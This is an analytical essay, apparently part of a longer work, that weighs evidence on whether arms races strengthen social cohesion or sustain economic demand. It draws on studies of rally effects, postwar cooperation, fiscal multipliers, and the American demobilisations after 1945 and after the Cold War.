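A rally effect is a short-lived rise in support for a government during an international crisis. The political scientist John Mueller set out the standard version of the idea in "Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson" (1970), which tried to explain changes in American presidents' approval ratings. He counted an event as a rally point if it was international, involved the United States and the president directly, and was specific, dramatic and sharply focused. He left out gradual developments because he expected their effect on opinion to be diffuse. His criteria would exclude most of an arms race, which consists largely of budgets and construction schedules.

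Mueller's list included two dramatic moments in an arms race, the Soviet Union's first atomic test and its launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It also included meetings between American and Soviet leaders. If a friendly summit can raise a president's approval as a Soviet bomb test does, people may be responding to a dramatic event centred on the president rather than to an enemy.

Most later estimates of how much a foreign crisis raises a leader's approval are small. Bradley Lian and John Oneal, in "Presidents, the Use of Military Force, and Public Opinion" (1993), examined 102 American uses of force between 1950 and 1984 and found an average change in presidential approval of zero. A few events have had much larger effects. George W. Bush's approval rose from 51 to 86 percent within days of the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, but it was back near its starting point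 about two years later. George H. W. Bush's approval reached 89 percent at the end of the Gulf War in 1991, but he lost the 1992 election.

Approval of a president is also a poor measure of cohesion, since it can rise among his own supporters alone. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), the political scientist Rachel Myrick used a better measure, the gap between the ratings that the president's own party and the other party gave him. She matched security crises to 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012. During a crisis the gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average). By the next survey, usually a week or two later, about half of this effect had gone, and Myrick could no longer distinguish the rest from chance. Crises that led to violence had a somewhat larger effect. But the difference in the gap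 between an election year and an ordinary year was two to four times as large as the effect of a crisis.

### Cooperation after war

War itself has a more lasting effect on some people. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies of people who had lived through wars in countries such as Uganda, Sierra Leone and Nepal. Most compared people in the same country who had suffered different amounts of violence. The table gives the estimated effect of exposure to violence in standard deviations, with a range where two statistical methods gave different answers.

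| Outcome | Effect of exposure to war violence |
|---|---|
| All measures combined | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Leading or taking part in community activities | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Trust that people report in surveys | −0.04 to 0 |
| Generosity and cooperation in games with one's own group | 0.24 to 0.25 |
| Generosity and cooperation in games with outsiders | 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero |

An effect of 0.08 would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile, and an effect of 0.25 to about the 60th. The increase doesn't seem to fade over the dozen or so years that most of the studies cover.

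The extra cooperation mostly stays within the group. In one experiment in Sierra Leone, people who had experienced violence eight years earlier were 23 percentage points less selfish than others when dividing rewards with someone from their own village. They were no more generous than others towards people from a distant village. In another experiment, young footballers who had seen more of the war gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and received more yellow and red cards.

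This would help a country only if people saw the whole country as their "own group". Neighbours often fought each other in Tajikistan's civil war, and people who had seen more violence later trusted others in their village less. One of the 16 studies used surveys from 35 countries, mostly in Europe and the former Soviet Union. People whose families had suffered in wars took part in more community groups but had less trust in central government, which counts against the argument that an enemy makes people loyal to the state.

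An external enemy may not be what makes victims of war more cooperative, since Bauer and colleagues found that victims of crime also became more cooperative, by about as much or slightly more. They also warn that comparing individuals within a country cannot show what war does to the country as a whole. It is therefore hard to learn much about arms races from these studies, which show that suffering violence makes people somewhat more helpful to those around them, because a peaceful arms race involves no such violence.

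### When threats divide

Myrick also studied Congress, using a program to guess a speaker's party from what he or she said about a foreign country. The guesses should be more accurate when the parties talk about that country differently. They were about one percentage point less accurate during severe crises than in other periods for the same country. This small effect disappeared when she compared the country with others that Congress was discussing at the same time. There is weak evidence that crises in recent decades have coincided with slightly more disagreement between the parties.

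Within two years of the September 2001 attacks, the partisan gap in presidential approval and partisanship in speeches about foreign adversaries had both reached record highs. Americans also divided along party lines over COVID-19, a disease that could infect anyone. Whether people see a threat as common to all, as Coser's condition requires, therefore seems to depend on what their political leaders tell them as well as on the threat itself.

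A threat can also unite most of a population against the rest, as Simmel's remark about tolerance suggests. In 1937 the Soviet government deported about 170,000 ethnic Koreans from its Far East to Central Asia because it feared that some would spy for Japan. The two countries were not at war, but both were building up their forces along the border with Manchuria. The United States began loyalty investigations of federal employees in 1947, and over the next decade it dismissed about 2,700 and about 12,000 resigned. There were Soviet spies in Washington, but the investigators also drove out people only because they had once belonged to a political group or were homosexual. As in Merton's example of propaganda, some of the apparent unity of those years probably came from fear.

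*Report from Iron Mountain* and most other versions of the argument assume that governments want a united country. In *United We Stand?*, Aaron Belkin argues that rulers who fear a coup sometimes want division, at least in their armies. In his cases, which include Syria and post-Soviet Georgia, leaders used international conflict to create rivalries within their own forces so that no group of officers could easily seize power. This may have stabilised their regimes, but it did so by making the armed forces less cohesive.

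Even when a threat unites a group, the group may not work better. Rempel and Fisher (1997), in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, found that groups solved problems less well after large increases in perceived threat, whether or not they had become more cohesive. Groups that reported high and rising cohesion also did worse, however much the perceived threat had grown. These results fit the theory of groupthink, in which people avoid raising doubts to preserve the group's agreement.

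### Desch and the end of the Cold War

The end of the Cold War let social scientists see what happens when a great threat recedes. In *War and strong states, peace and weak states?*, Michael Desch (1996) argued that the two world wars and the Cold War had strengthened states by increasing both their cohesion and their scope, meaning the range of things they do. This extended an older argument that European rulers built their tax systems because they needed money for wars. Desch suggested that the world might enter a "threat trough", a period of much less competition over security. He expected some states to disintegrate and many others to stop growing, though he did not think the state itself would disappear.

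Events in the early 1990s seemed to support Desch, and most of them had happened before he wrote. Yugoslavia began to break up in 1991, the Soviet Union dissolved that December, and Czechoslovakia split at the end of 1992. All three were federations of several nations, and in each the communist party had recently lost its monopoly on power, which could explain the break-ups even if the receding threat played no part. The case for Desch is probably strongest in Yugoslavia, where fear of a Soviet invasion had given people a reason to stay together. But Yugoslavia had also been through a decade of economic trouble, and nationalists had come to power in several of its republics.

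The Western alliance is a better test, because its members lost the same enemy at about the same time and kept their political systems. None of NATO's sixteen members in 1989 broke up, and Germany reunified. Canada came closest to breaking up, when 49 percent of Quebec's voters supported sovereignty in a 1995 referendum, up from 40 percent in 1980. That rise fits Desch's argument, but Canadians had also just failed twice to agree on a new constitution. Cohesion increased in Denmark, which had spent the Cold War at the edge of the Soviet bloc. The share of Danes who said that most people can be trusted rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 79 percent in 2009.

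American political parties grew further apart after 1989, and several writers have blamed the loss of the Soviet enemy. But Myrick found that partisanship in speeches about international crises had been rising since the 1970s, well before the Soviet Union collapsed. She points to domestic causes, such as the southern states' move to the Republican Party and new rules in Congress that rewarded party discipline.

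Survey results on trust in government are more mixed. According to the American National Election Studies, 41 percent of Americans in 1988 trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. That share fell to 21 percent by 1994, as Desch might have predicted, but rose to 44 percent by 2000, when the United States still had no rival of comparable strength. The recovery suggests that even if Americans' trust had come to depend on the Cold War, it could return without a similar rivalry. However, the recession of the early 1990s and the boom that followed could also explain these changes.

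### Rivalry in peacetime

Very little research isolates the effect of a long peacetime arms build-up on social cohesion. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a useful case because Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who built the German fleet, hoped it would win people over to the monarchy and away from socialism. The fleet became popular with the middle class. But the Social Democrats, who opposed the arms budgets, increased their share of the vote from 27 percent in 1898, when parliament passed the first of Tirpitz's naval laws, to 35 percent in 1912, when they became the largest party.

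Britain was also divided. It lost about 40 million working days to strikes in 1912, and by the spring of 1914 people in Ulster who opposed Irish self-government had armed themselves to resist it.

In August 1914 Germany's Social Democrats voted to fund the war. British trade unions called off strikes, and the leaders of the Ulster movement told their followers to enlist. The outbreak of war made both countries more united within days, which years of the arms race had not done. That unity didn't last in Germany, where the Social Democrats split over the war in 1917. It's hard to find any sign that the naval race kept Britain and Germany from being still more divided before the war, though it may have.

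The American record during the Cold War is similar. About three-quarters of Americans trusted their government in 1964 and only a quarter in 1980, although the nuclear arms race continued throughout. The Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal explain much of the fall, so the arms race may have limited the damage, but it didn't prevent it. Trust then rose to 44 percent by 1984, during a large military build-up under Ronald Reagan. This rise is some of the best evidence for the argument. However, the economy was also recovering from a deep recession, and the parties in Congress were still becoming more polarized.

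In June 2019, Myrick tested the effect of a peacetime rival in a survey experiment with 2,500 American adults. Four-fifths read a short report on the threat from China, which mentioned its growing military influence and nuclear capabilities, and the rest read nothing. Some versions attributed the report to nonpartisan experts and others to the Trump administration. Everyone then rated Democrats and Republicans on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had read nothing rated their own party 53 points higher than the other one. The report reduced this difference by only one to three points, a change that could easily have been due to chance, even when it described a coming "ideological battle" between the two countries.

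The source of the report did affect how people saw China. The gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether China was a threat was only a third as large when the report came from experts as it was without any report, and twice as large when it came from the Trump administration. A report from the administration also roughly doubled the gap over using military force against China.

A later experiment, *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* by Yeung and Xu, also found that reading about the Chinese threat doesn't make Americans dislike the other party any less, but it didn't drive them further apart either. Democrats and Republicans became more willing to support an assertive foreign policy by about the same amount, whether the warning came from the Biden or the Trump administration. Myrick's result about divisive messengers may therefore not be general, but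 both studies found no unifying effect.

Neither experiment can settle the matter. All the participants, including those given nothing to read, already lived in a country with China as a rival, and reading a few paragraphs is a weak substitute for decades of rivalry. Myrick also suggests that threats may do more to unite small states or states with hostile neighbours, and cites work on Greece, where the threat from Turkey led to a more centralised government. But a government can centralise without society becoming more cohesive, as Simmel's remarks on despotism and war suggest.

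In *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry*, Bak, Chávez and Rider (2020) looked at rivalries across many countries, including rivalries without any fighting. They argue that a threat from a rival affects a government's supporters and opponents differently, and that it inflames unrest among the opponents. One plausible reason is that a government busy with a foreign rival has fewer soldiers and less money to spare at home, which its opponents may see as an opportunity.

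Rivalry may also tempt leaders to seek a rally effect. *Rivalry and diversionary uses of force* (2004) reports that high inflation makes a government more likely to start a military dispute if it has a rival, and less likely if it doesn't. A rivalry that leaders value for the unity it brings could therefore lead to unnecessary fighting.

### Unity without an enemy

If societies do need something to unite them, the civilian conscription that William James proposed in "The Moral Equivalent of War" (1910) would serve the same purpose as a rival. All young men would spend some years in an army "enlisted against *Nature*", and James suggested sending them to coal mines, freight trains, fishing fleets in December, road-building and dishwashing. He hoped they would learn discipline and come home with a sense of duty to the community and better ideas about how other people live.

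Nobody has tested the plan as James described it. Nazi Germany made six months of labour service compulsory for young men in 1935, but did so to prepare them for the army, so the scheme provides no evidence about replacing one. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which the US government ran from 1933 to 1942, was closer in spirit to James's plan. About three million young men volunteered to plant trees, fight fires and build parks. Anna Aizer and colleagues, in "Do Youth Employment Programs Work?" (2020), found that men who served longer later earned more and lived longer. These findings are little evidence of whether the men trusted other Americans more.

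Cecilia Mo and Katharine Conn came closer to James's purpose in "When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?" (2018). They studied Teach For America, which sends graduates to teach in poor schools for two years, and compared applicants who were narrowly accepted with similar ones who were narrowly rejected. Those who served became more likely to see poverty as a result of unfairness and felt closer to the minorities they had taught. But the participants were ambitious volunteers, whereas James wanted to conscript everyone.

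Salma Mousa tested Sherif's shared goals more carefully in "Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq" (2020). She randomly added Muslim players to some amateur football teams of Christians displaced by the war. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But the experience did not clearly change their behavior outside football, such as whether they visited a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city.

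In "Types of Contact" (2021), Matt Lowe ran cricket leagues for young men of different castes in India. Men who shared a team with other castes made more friends across caste lines, while playing against other castes tended to have the opposite effect. This fits the claim that a team unites against its opponents, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivalry within a society is good for its cohesion. A football or cricket team has a shared goal and a shared rival, so these experiments cannot separate the effects of the two. Sherif's experiment with the broken water supply could, because the boys shared a goal but had no opponent.

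The main weakness of all this evidence is its small scale. Fixing a water pipe can unite 22 boys who all need water, but the citizens of a large country may not notice a common project or agree that it is worth the money. Some of Coser's conditions probably apply here too, since people who don't care whether their country survives are unlikely to work hard on its roads. But a shared project doesn't require anyone to fear foreigners or suspect neighbours. So if it fails to unite people, the government has mostly wasted money, whereas a failed attempt to unite them through an arms race still leaves the country with an armed rival.

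## Military spending and economic demand

An arms race that fails to unite people may still keep them in work. Economists call the use of military spending to sustain demand and employment military Keynesianism, whether or not the government intends it. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1936 that an economy can stay in a slump because people and firms don't buy enough of what it could produce. The argument that societies need an arms race for this reason has four steps:

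1. Modern economies tend to have too little demand, so workers and factories stand idle.
2. Private buyers won't make up the shortage, so the government has to spend more.
3. Business leaders and voters accept large military budgets but block civilian spending on the same scale.
4. Only an arms race can justify such budgets year after year, so ending it would bring back mass unemployment.

Many economists accept some version of the first two steps of the argument, at least for slumps. But these steps are no reason to prefer battleships to hospitals, because a welder spends his wages in the same shops whichever he builds. The claim that arms races are necessary depends on the political premise that governments can't get civilian spending approved. If they can, that spending can support demand without an arms race.

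### Why business might prefer weapons

*Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), by the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, gives the best-known account of why civilian spending meets resistance. Kalecki thought economists already knew how to achieve full employment. A government could borrow to build schools or pay family allowances until everyone had a job, and prices would start to climb only if it kept adding demand after that. Yet in the 1930s big business had opposed such policies in the United States, France and Germany before Hitler, even though a boom would have raised profits.

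Kalecki suggested three reasons why business leaders oppose government spending to create jobs. First, when employment depends on business confidence, governments have to avoid upsetting business, and they lose this reason for caution once they learn to create jobs themselves. Second, business leaders dislike what the government may spend the money on. A government that runs out of roads to build may nationalise the railways, and subsidies to ordinary consumers offend the principle that people should earn their bread. Third, employers can't keep discipline by threatening to fire people who can easily find another job. Kalecki thought business leaders valued discipline in the factories more than profits.

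The Nazis overcame all three objections. Big business shared control of the state, the money went on armaments, and the government suppressed the trade unions. Kalecki did not think this was stable, because rearmament led other countries to rearm and the aim shifted from providing jobs to getting as many weapons as possible. The result was a shortage of labour, lower consumption than full employment would have allowed, and finally war.

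In 1943 Kalecki expected democracies to borrow for public works in a slump and then, under pressure from business, to cut the deficit in the boom and cause another slump. He called this a "political business cycle" and thought the United States had already been through something like it in 1937 and 1938. His argument predicts mild, repeated slumps rather than collapse in a democracy without an arms race, and he did not conclude that democracies need weapons. By the mid-1950s, however, he gave armaments a larger part in explaining American prosperity.

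The American Marxists Baran and Sweezy (1966) went further, arguing in *Monopoly Capital* that an economy of large corporations has a permanent and growing shortage of demand. According to Monthly Review, the socialist magazine that Sweezy helped to found, the theory rests on the propositions that wages don't keep up with productivity and that capitalists' own consumption and investment don't grow fast enough to make up the difference. Suppose output per worker rises by 3 percent a year and wages by 2 percent. Each year workers can buy a smaller share of what they make, and someone else has to buy the rest or the factories will cut production.

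Baran and Sweezy considered several possible sources of demand, including the advertising industry, civilian government and finance, but thought that class interests kept civilian spending too low. Military spending doesn't compete with private firms, and they thought it also protected American business abroad. According to an article in MR Online, there is also no limit to its size. This matters for the claim about arms races because a growing shortage of demand requires a growing military budget, which a fixed arsenal would not provide. Baran and Sweezy saw a practical limit, however, which communist.red, a Marxist site, traces to modern weapons' reliance on technology. A billion dollars spent on missiles employs fewer soldiers and factory workers than a billion spent on rifles and uniforms.

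A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that the book indiscriminately explains everything as a defence of class interests. If so, no decision by Congress could count against the political premise, as with the Marxist accounts of the state that Elster criticised. Testing the premise requires finding out how much civilian spending governments have managed to approve, and whether economies did badly when military spending fell.

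### The fiscal multiplier

How much output an economy loses from a cut in military spending depends on the fiscal multiplier, the change in total output produced by one extra unit of government spending. If the government spends an extra dollar and output rises by 80 cents, the multiplier is 0.8.

In an invented example, an economy has an output of 100, of which the military buys 5. The government cuts military spending by 2. With a multiplier of 0.8, output falls by 1.6, to 98.4. If the government then spends 2 on hospitals and roads, and the multiplier for civilian spending is only 0.6, output rises by 1.2, to 99.6.

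In this example, military spending raises output more than civilian spending does, and switching to civilian spending lowers output by 0.4. The government could close that gap by spending about 2.7 on hospitals and roads instead of 2, since 2.7 times 0.6 is about 1.6. A lower multiplier makes civilian spending a more expensive way to raise output, but doesn't rule it out. Weapons would be necessary on economic grounds alone only if the civilian multiplier were close to zero.

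The example also shows why output can be a misleading measure of welfare. After the military cut, and before any new civilian spending, output is 98.4, of which the military buys 3. That leaves 95.4 for civilian use, compared with 95 before the cut. Whenever the multiplier is below 1, a military cut reduces total output but leaves more of it for civilian use, although some people may still lose their jobs.

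### What economists have measured

Multipliers are hard to measure because governments often spend more when the economy is weak, which can make it look as if spending causes slumps. Economists avoid this problem by studying defence spending. As the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out, governments don't set defence budgets according to the state of the economy, and those budgets change by very large amounts. American data are especially useful because most of the fighting that caused these changes happened outside the United States.

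*Macroeconomic Effects From Government Purchases and Taxes* (Barro and Redlick, 2011) used annual American data that include the Second World War. Valerie Ramey used the business press to work out when firms first learned that military spending would rise, since they may hire people before the government pays for anything. She and Sarah Zubairy later extended this work to a longer period. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson compared American states. When national military spending rises, orders increase much more in California than in Illinois, so they measured how much faster output grew in states like California.

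| Estimate | What it compares | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Barro and Redlick, 2011 | National output before and after changes in defence spending | 0.4 to 0.5 in the same year, 0.6 to 0.7 over two years |
| Ramey, 2011 | National output before and after news of a military build-up | About 1 |
| Ramey and Zubairy, 2018 | The same, over a longer period with both world wars | About two-thirds |
| Nakamura and Steinsson, 2014 | States with many and few military orders | 1.5 |

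Barro and Redlick found that the multiplier is 0.1 to 0.2 higher when people expect a change in military spending to last, as they might in a long arms race, but that this spending reduces other parts of output, especially investment. They could not estimate a reliable multiplier for civilian purchases, so their work doesn't show whether weapons or roads create more jobs. But Nakamura and Steinsson's figure for military orders is close to what other economists have found for health care, infrastructure and local public spending from similar comparisons between places. This suggests that civilian spending is a good substitute for military spending.

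Ilzetzki (2025), in *Guns and Growth*, a review for the Kiel Institute, a German economic research organisation, explains why the regional figure is so much higher than most national ones. When military spending rises across the United States, the central bank may raise interest rates to prevent inflation, and taxes may rise. Both reduce private spending in California and Illinois alike, even when the orders go to California, so comparing the two states leaves these effects out. The regional multiplier shows roughly what would happen nationally if the central bank left interest rates unchanged and the government borrowed most of the money.

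The regional estimate suggests that a state that loses military orders worth 2 percent of its output could end up about 3 percent poorer relative to other states, which is a good reason to fear dependence on those orders. The national estimate is better for judging whether the whole country needs the arms race, because the country's own taxpayers have to pay for it.

The national estimates also make it doubtful that demand is always short. If idle workers and machines were normal, as Baran and Sweezy believed, new military orders could use them without taking from private buyers, and the multiplier should be at least 1. Most national estimates are lower. Demand could still fall short in slumps, but economists disagree about whether the multiplier is higher then. Alan Auerbach and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found that it is, while Ramey and Zubairy found no difference for American military spending.

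Economists use defence budgets to measure multipliers because these budgets follow wars and foreign threats rather than the state of the economy. For the same reason, they are poor at steadying an economy, which needs more spending in slumps and less in booms. *Report from Iron Mountain* compares military spending to a flywheel, but during the Korean War it destabilised the American economy. According to Ilzetzki, American government spending rose from 16 to 24 percent of GDP (the total value of what a country produces in a year) in the first eighteen months. Households expected shortages and rushed to buy durable goods, so prices jumped. When the shortages didn't come, households stopped buying, prices fell, and a recession followed. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower also tried to pay for the war with taxes, and the top rate of income tax reached 92 percent. Economic growth was more volatile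 in those years than at any time since.

### European rearmament

Europe has been rearming since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim for core defence spending of 3.5 percent of GDP by 2035. Ilzetzki conservatively estimated that increasing defence spending from 2 to 3.5 percent of GDP would raise Europe's output by 0.9 to 1.5 percent, which implies a multiplier of 0.6 to 1. The European Commission's spring 2025 forecast put the gain from a similar increase lower, at about 0.5 percent of output by 2028.

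Imports and taxes could make the gain smaller still. European governments buy nearly 80 percent of their military equipment from outside the European Union, and those orders create few jobs at home. Poland, which has rearmed faster than almost any other EU member, has bought mostly from the United States and South Korea, although Polish factories will build some of the Korean tanks. Ilzetzki warns that the effect on output could even be negative if governments immediately raise taxes to cover the cost. In *Guns and butter*, Marzian and Trebesch studied 114 military spending booms in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022 and found that governments paid for wartime booms mainly by borrowing, but for smaller peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes. Peacetime arms races may therefore raise demand less than the wars that dominate many multiplier estimates.

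Ilzetzki thinks governments should base decisions about rearming on strategy rather than on helping the economy, and that the costs are bearable. He also objects to fixing defence spending as a share of GDP, because spending would then fall in a recession, when the economy most needs the orders, and rise in a boom.

European countries had spent little on arms for decades, yet unemployment in the European Union was about 6 percent when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the lowest since comparable records started in 2000. Military Keynesianism would have predicted higher unemployment.

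### The American demobilisation of 1945 to 1947

The end of the Second World War is the most drastic test of what happens when military demand falls sharply. U.S. defence spending fell from 37.5 percent of GDP in the 1945 fiscal year to 19.2 percent in 1946, according to budget tables in FRASER, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The U.S. government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1992* lists defence outlays of $12.8 billion for 1947, about 5.5 percent of GDP. Thirteen million people left the armed forces.

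Many economists expected mass unemployment. In August 1945 a government office predicted that 8 million people, over 13 percent of the civilian labour force, could be out of work by the following spring. The economist Everett Hagen forecast 14.8 percent, according to the Independent Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Unemployment rose from about 1 percent in the first half of 1945 to a peak of 4.2 percent in the spring of 1946, then stayed just below 4 percent until a recession in 1949.

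Fujita, Ramey and Roded (2024), in *Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?*, investigated why unemployment rose so little when real GDP fell by 24 percent. Based on the usual relation between output and jobs, unemployment should have risen by 12 percentage points, but it rose by only 3. One reason is that many people stopped looking for work. Veterans took long holidays or went to college, and many women aged 20 to 44 left the labour force. People with jobs also worked shorter hours, and output per hour changed.

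The unemployment rate could therefore omit people who wanted jobs but had given up looking. Fujita and colleagues cite surveys in which most women who left the workforce said they had done so by choice. But Rose found in *The Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation* that returning veterans and cuts in war industries pushed out many women who wanted to keep working. Both accounts may be true of different women, but Rose's finding means that the unemployment rate understates the damage.

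Fujita and colleagues also followed individual workers month by month, using interviews from 1951 about their past jobs. Of 290 people who lost their jobs around the end of the war, 86 percent were working again a year later, and about four-fifths of those had moved to a different industry. The share of the group making durable goods, a category that includes ships and aircraft, fell from 64 percent before the job losses to 24 percent a year afterwards. The workers ended up in somewhat worse-paid occupations than they had held during the war, although the loss was smaller than laid-off workers have suffered in later decades. The interviews included only people who worked in 1950, so the sample leaves out anyone who never found another job.

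Some places lost far more than the national figures show. The Kaiser shipyards in Richmond, California, employed about 90,000 people at their wartime peak, and the city's population roughly quadrupled. The yards closed soon after the war, but most of the newcomers stayed, and many of the black workers who had come from the South struggled to find other jobs. But Ilzetzki cites research by Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum which found that public investment in wartime plants brought lasting benefits to their communities.

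Private spending replaced the lost demand, as families bought cars, refrigerators and houses, and firms replaced worn-out equipment. In Fujita and colleagues' model, the war had used up so much of the country's capacity that it was left with too few houses, machines and cars, and building them became profitable as soon as the government stopped buying weapons. They doubt that money saved during years of rationing was as important to the spending as is popularly thought, since households as a whole didn't run down their financial assets. If the model is right, military spending had held back the private demand that later took its place.

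A rough calculation fits this account. Government purchases had been almost half of GDP and fell by 70 percent, a drop equal to about 35 percent of GDP. Total output fell by only 24 percent, so private output must have grown by an amount equal to about 11 percent of the old GDP. The fall in total output also overstates the loss to ordinary people, since much of the lost output was ammunition.

Unemployment reached almost 8 percent in 1949 but was down to 5.4 percent in June 1950, the month North Korea invaded, so the recovery came before the Korean War. This weakens the argument that the economy needed arms again once the one-off shortage of houses and cars had ended. Defenders of the necessity claim have a better objection, which is that the United States never fully disarmed. The U.S. government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2002, Historical Tables* puts defence and international spending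 together at between 5 and 8 percent of GDP from 1947 to 1950. The demobilisation shows that a country can lose most of its military demand very quickly without mass unemployment, but it doesn't show what happens at much lower levels of spending.

### Cuts after the Cold War

The later cuts were smaller and slower, and came at the end of an arms race. American defence spending peaked at 6.5 percent of GDP under Ronald Reagan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Percentages of Reality*. It began to fall in 1986, fell faster after the Soviet collapse, and was about 3 percent by 2000.

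US unemployment rose from 5.2 percent in June 1990 to 7.8 percent two years later. The military cuts explain only part of this rise, because a recession had started in the summer of 1990 after an increase in oil prices and a banking crisis. Unemployment then fell almost continuously to about 4 percent in 2000, when output was about 40 percent higher than in 1990. One would expect this pattern if the economy had relied on the arms race for some of its demand but could grow without it.

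The cuts were small compared with ordinary growth. With a multiplier of 0.8, a fall in military spending equal to 3.5 percent of GDP lowers output by 2.8 percent, compared with keeping the military share constant. Over fourteen years, that is 0.2 percent a year, in an economy that normally grew by about 3 percent a year.

The losses were much worse in some regions. Southern California's aerospace industry lost well over 100,000 jobs. Unemployment in the state reached almost 10 percent around the end of 1992 and didn't fall to about 5 percent until the end of the decade. The government also closed 97 major military bases in four rounds between 1988 and 1995. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that more than two-thirds of the affected communities had unemployment at or below the national average.

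Lower interest rates generated much of the demand that replaced military spending. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from about 8 percent in 1990 to 3 percent in 1992, which made it cheaper to buy houses and build factories. Consumer spending and investment in computers and telecommunications later drove a long boom. Ilzetzki is cautious about crediting this boom to the military cuts, because other countries also made cuts and grew more slowly. But the cuts did not prevent a boom, which is enough to count against the claim that arms races are necessary for economic stability.

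Baran and Sweezy listed finance among the other outlets for surplus and thought it would bring debt and instability. Their followers can point out that the 1990s boom ended in a stock market crash and the next one in the financial crisis of 2008. This is a fair criticism of the substitutes for military spending, but military spending did not prevent these crises either. It rose from about 3 percent of GDP in 2001 to more than 4.5 percent in 2010, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and unemployment still reached 10 percent in October 2009.

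Russia in the 1990s is the strongest evidence that economies need military spending to stay stable, but its arms cuts came as central planning, the currency and trade with the other Soviet republics were all breaking down. The government cut weapons orders by about two-thirds in 1992, and output fell by about 40 percent over the decade. Many towns had no employer except an arms factory. Poland had a much smaller arms industry and also went through a deep slump when it abandoned planning. After 1998 Russia grew quickly for a decade, although it was spending far less on arms than the Soviet Union had.

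Ilzetzki also reports that military spending and economic growth fell together in Europe and the United States, but he doesn't treat this as evidence that lower military spending slowed growth. In what is now the European Union, military spending fell from 5 percent of GDP in the 1960s to below 1.5 percent before the COVID-19 pandemic, while annual growth fell from over 4 percent to about 2 percent. Japan is a good reason for caution, because its growth fell from about 10 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1 percent in the 1990s even though its military spending stayed at about 1 percent of GDP throughout.

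### Rich countries with small military budgets

Industrial economies can have low unemployment without high military spending. In 2019 the United States spent 3.4 percent of GDP on its military and had 3.7 percent unemployment. Japan spent about 1 percent and had 2.4 percent unemployment. Austria and Switzerland each spent less than 1 percent and had about 4.5 percent unemployment. Greece spent about 2.5 percent, partly because of its rivalry with Turkey, and had 17 percent unemployment after a long debt crisis.

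A comparison of five countries in one year is weak evidence, and other causes of unemployment clearly matter more than military spending. Greece's high unemployment, for example, was not caused by its military spending. But there is also evidence from longer periods. Austria kept unemployment at around 2 percent through most of the 1970s, while many richer and better-armed countries had serious recessions. In Ireland, which spends even less on its military than Austria, unemployment rose to about 15 percent after the 2008 property crash and fell to about 5 percent by 2019 without an arms build-up.

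Since the Korean War, when American orders helped revive Japanese industry, demand from countries with large military budgets has probably done little to support the economies of countries with small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and spent 3.4 percent of its own output on the military in 2019. If 15 percent of that spending went to imports, the demand it created abroad equaled about 0.5 percent of American output, or less than 0.2 percent of the output of the rest of the world.

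A more serious objection is that Japan, Switzerland and Austria sold more abroad than they bought, at least for long periods, so foreign customers filled their gap in demand. Countries cannot all do this at once. Even so, military spending is only one of several ways to fill the gap, and domestic civilian spending is another.

### Can civilian spending win approval?

Kalecki's premise that government spending to maintain employment meets political resistance has some support. In 2009, after the financial crisis, Congress passed a stimulus of about $800 billion with no Republican votes in the House. Many economists thought it too small, but by 2011 both parties were arguing about how to cut the deficit, while unemployment was still around 9 percent.

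Civilian spending can also support demand. In 1947 Social Security, the American public pension programme, took 0.2 percent of GDP, and Medicare, which provides health care for the old, didn't yet exist. By 2000 the two programmes took about 6 percent, twice as much as defence. Payroll taxes cover most of the cost, so the programmes add less to demand than they would if the government borrowed the money. But pensions continue during a recession, and unemployment benefits rise automatically when people lose their jobs, so both steady demand better than an order for submarines does.

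Kalecki thought that subsidies to ordinary consumers would meet even more violent opposition than public works. In 2020 and 2021 the US government sent three rounds of cheques to most households and greatly increased unemployment benefits, as part of about $5 trillion in emergency spending. Congress passed the first of the spending laws almost unanimously, under a Republican president. Unemployment fell from almost 15 percent in April 2020 to below 4 percent at the end of 2021. Inflation then rose to 9 percent in 2022. Supply shortages and energy prices were partly to blame, but Congress had clearly created enough demand.

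An industry with something to gain can win civilian spending on a military scale and keep it, as happened with public works in Japan. The country spent heavily on them for decades, and in the mid-1990s its government invested about 6 percent of GDP in roads, dams and other projects, a larger share than the United States was then spending on defence. Construction firms and rural politicians supported the programme for much the same reasons that arms makers and their legislators support weapons. This is evidence against the objection that politicians approve such sums only in an emergency, which Kalecki predicted on the grounds that business resists permanent full employment. The programme is a poor model to copy, however, because much of the money went on bridges that few people used.

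Business leaders have often disliked civilian spending, and legislatures are often more willing to fund weapons. But military spending is necessary only if civilian spending cannot reach the scale needed to sustain demand. That seems false, since several rich democracies have spent that much on civilian programs.

### Melman's critique

Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, thought that military spending damaged the economy it was supposed to support. In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970) and *The Permanent War Economy* (1974), he argued that American contractors had little reason to keep costs down, because the Pentagon often paid them their costs plus a profit. He also argued that military work drew away engineers and capital that civilian industry needed, and he blamed it for the decline of American makers of machine tools, ships and other goods. He added that a weapon,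 unlike a lathe, can't be used to produce anything else.

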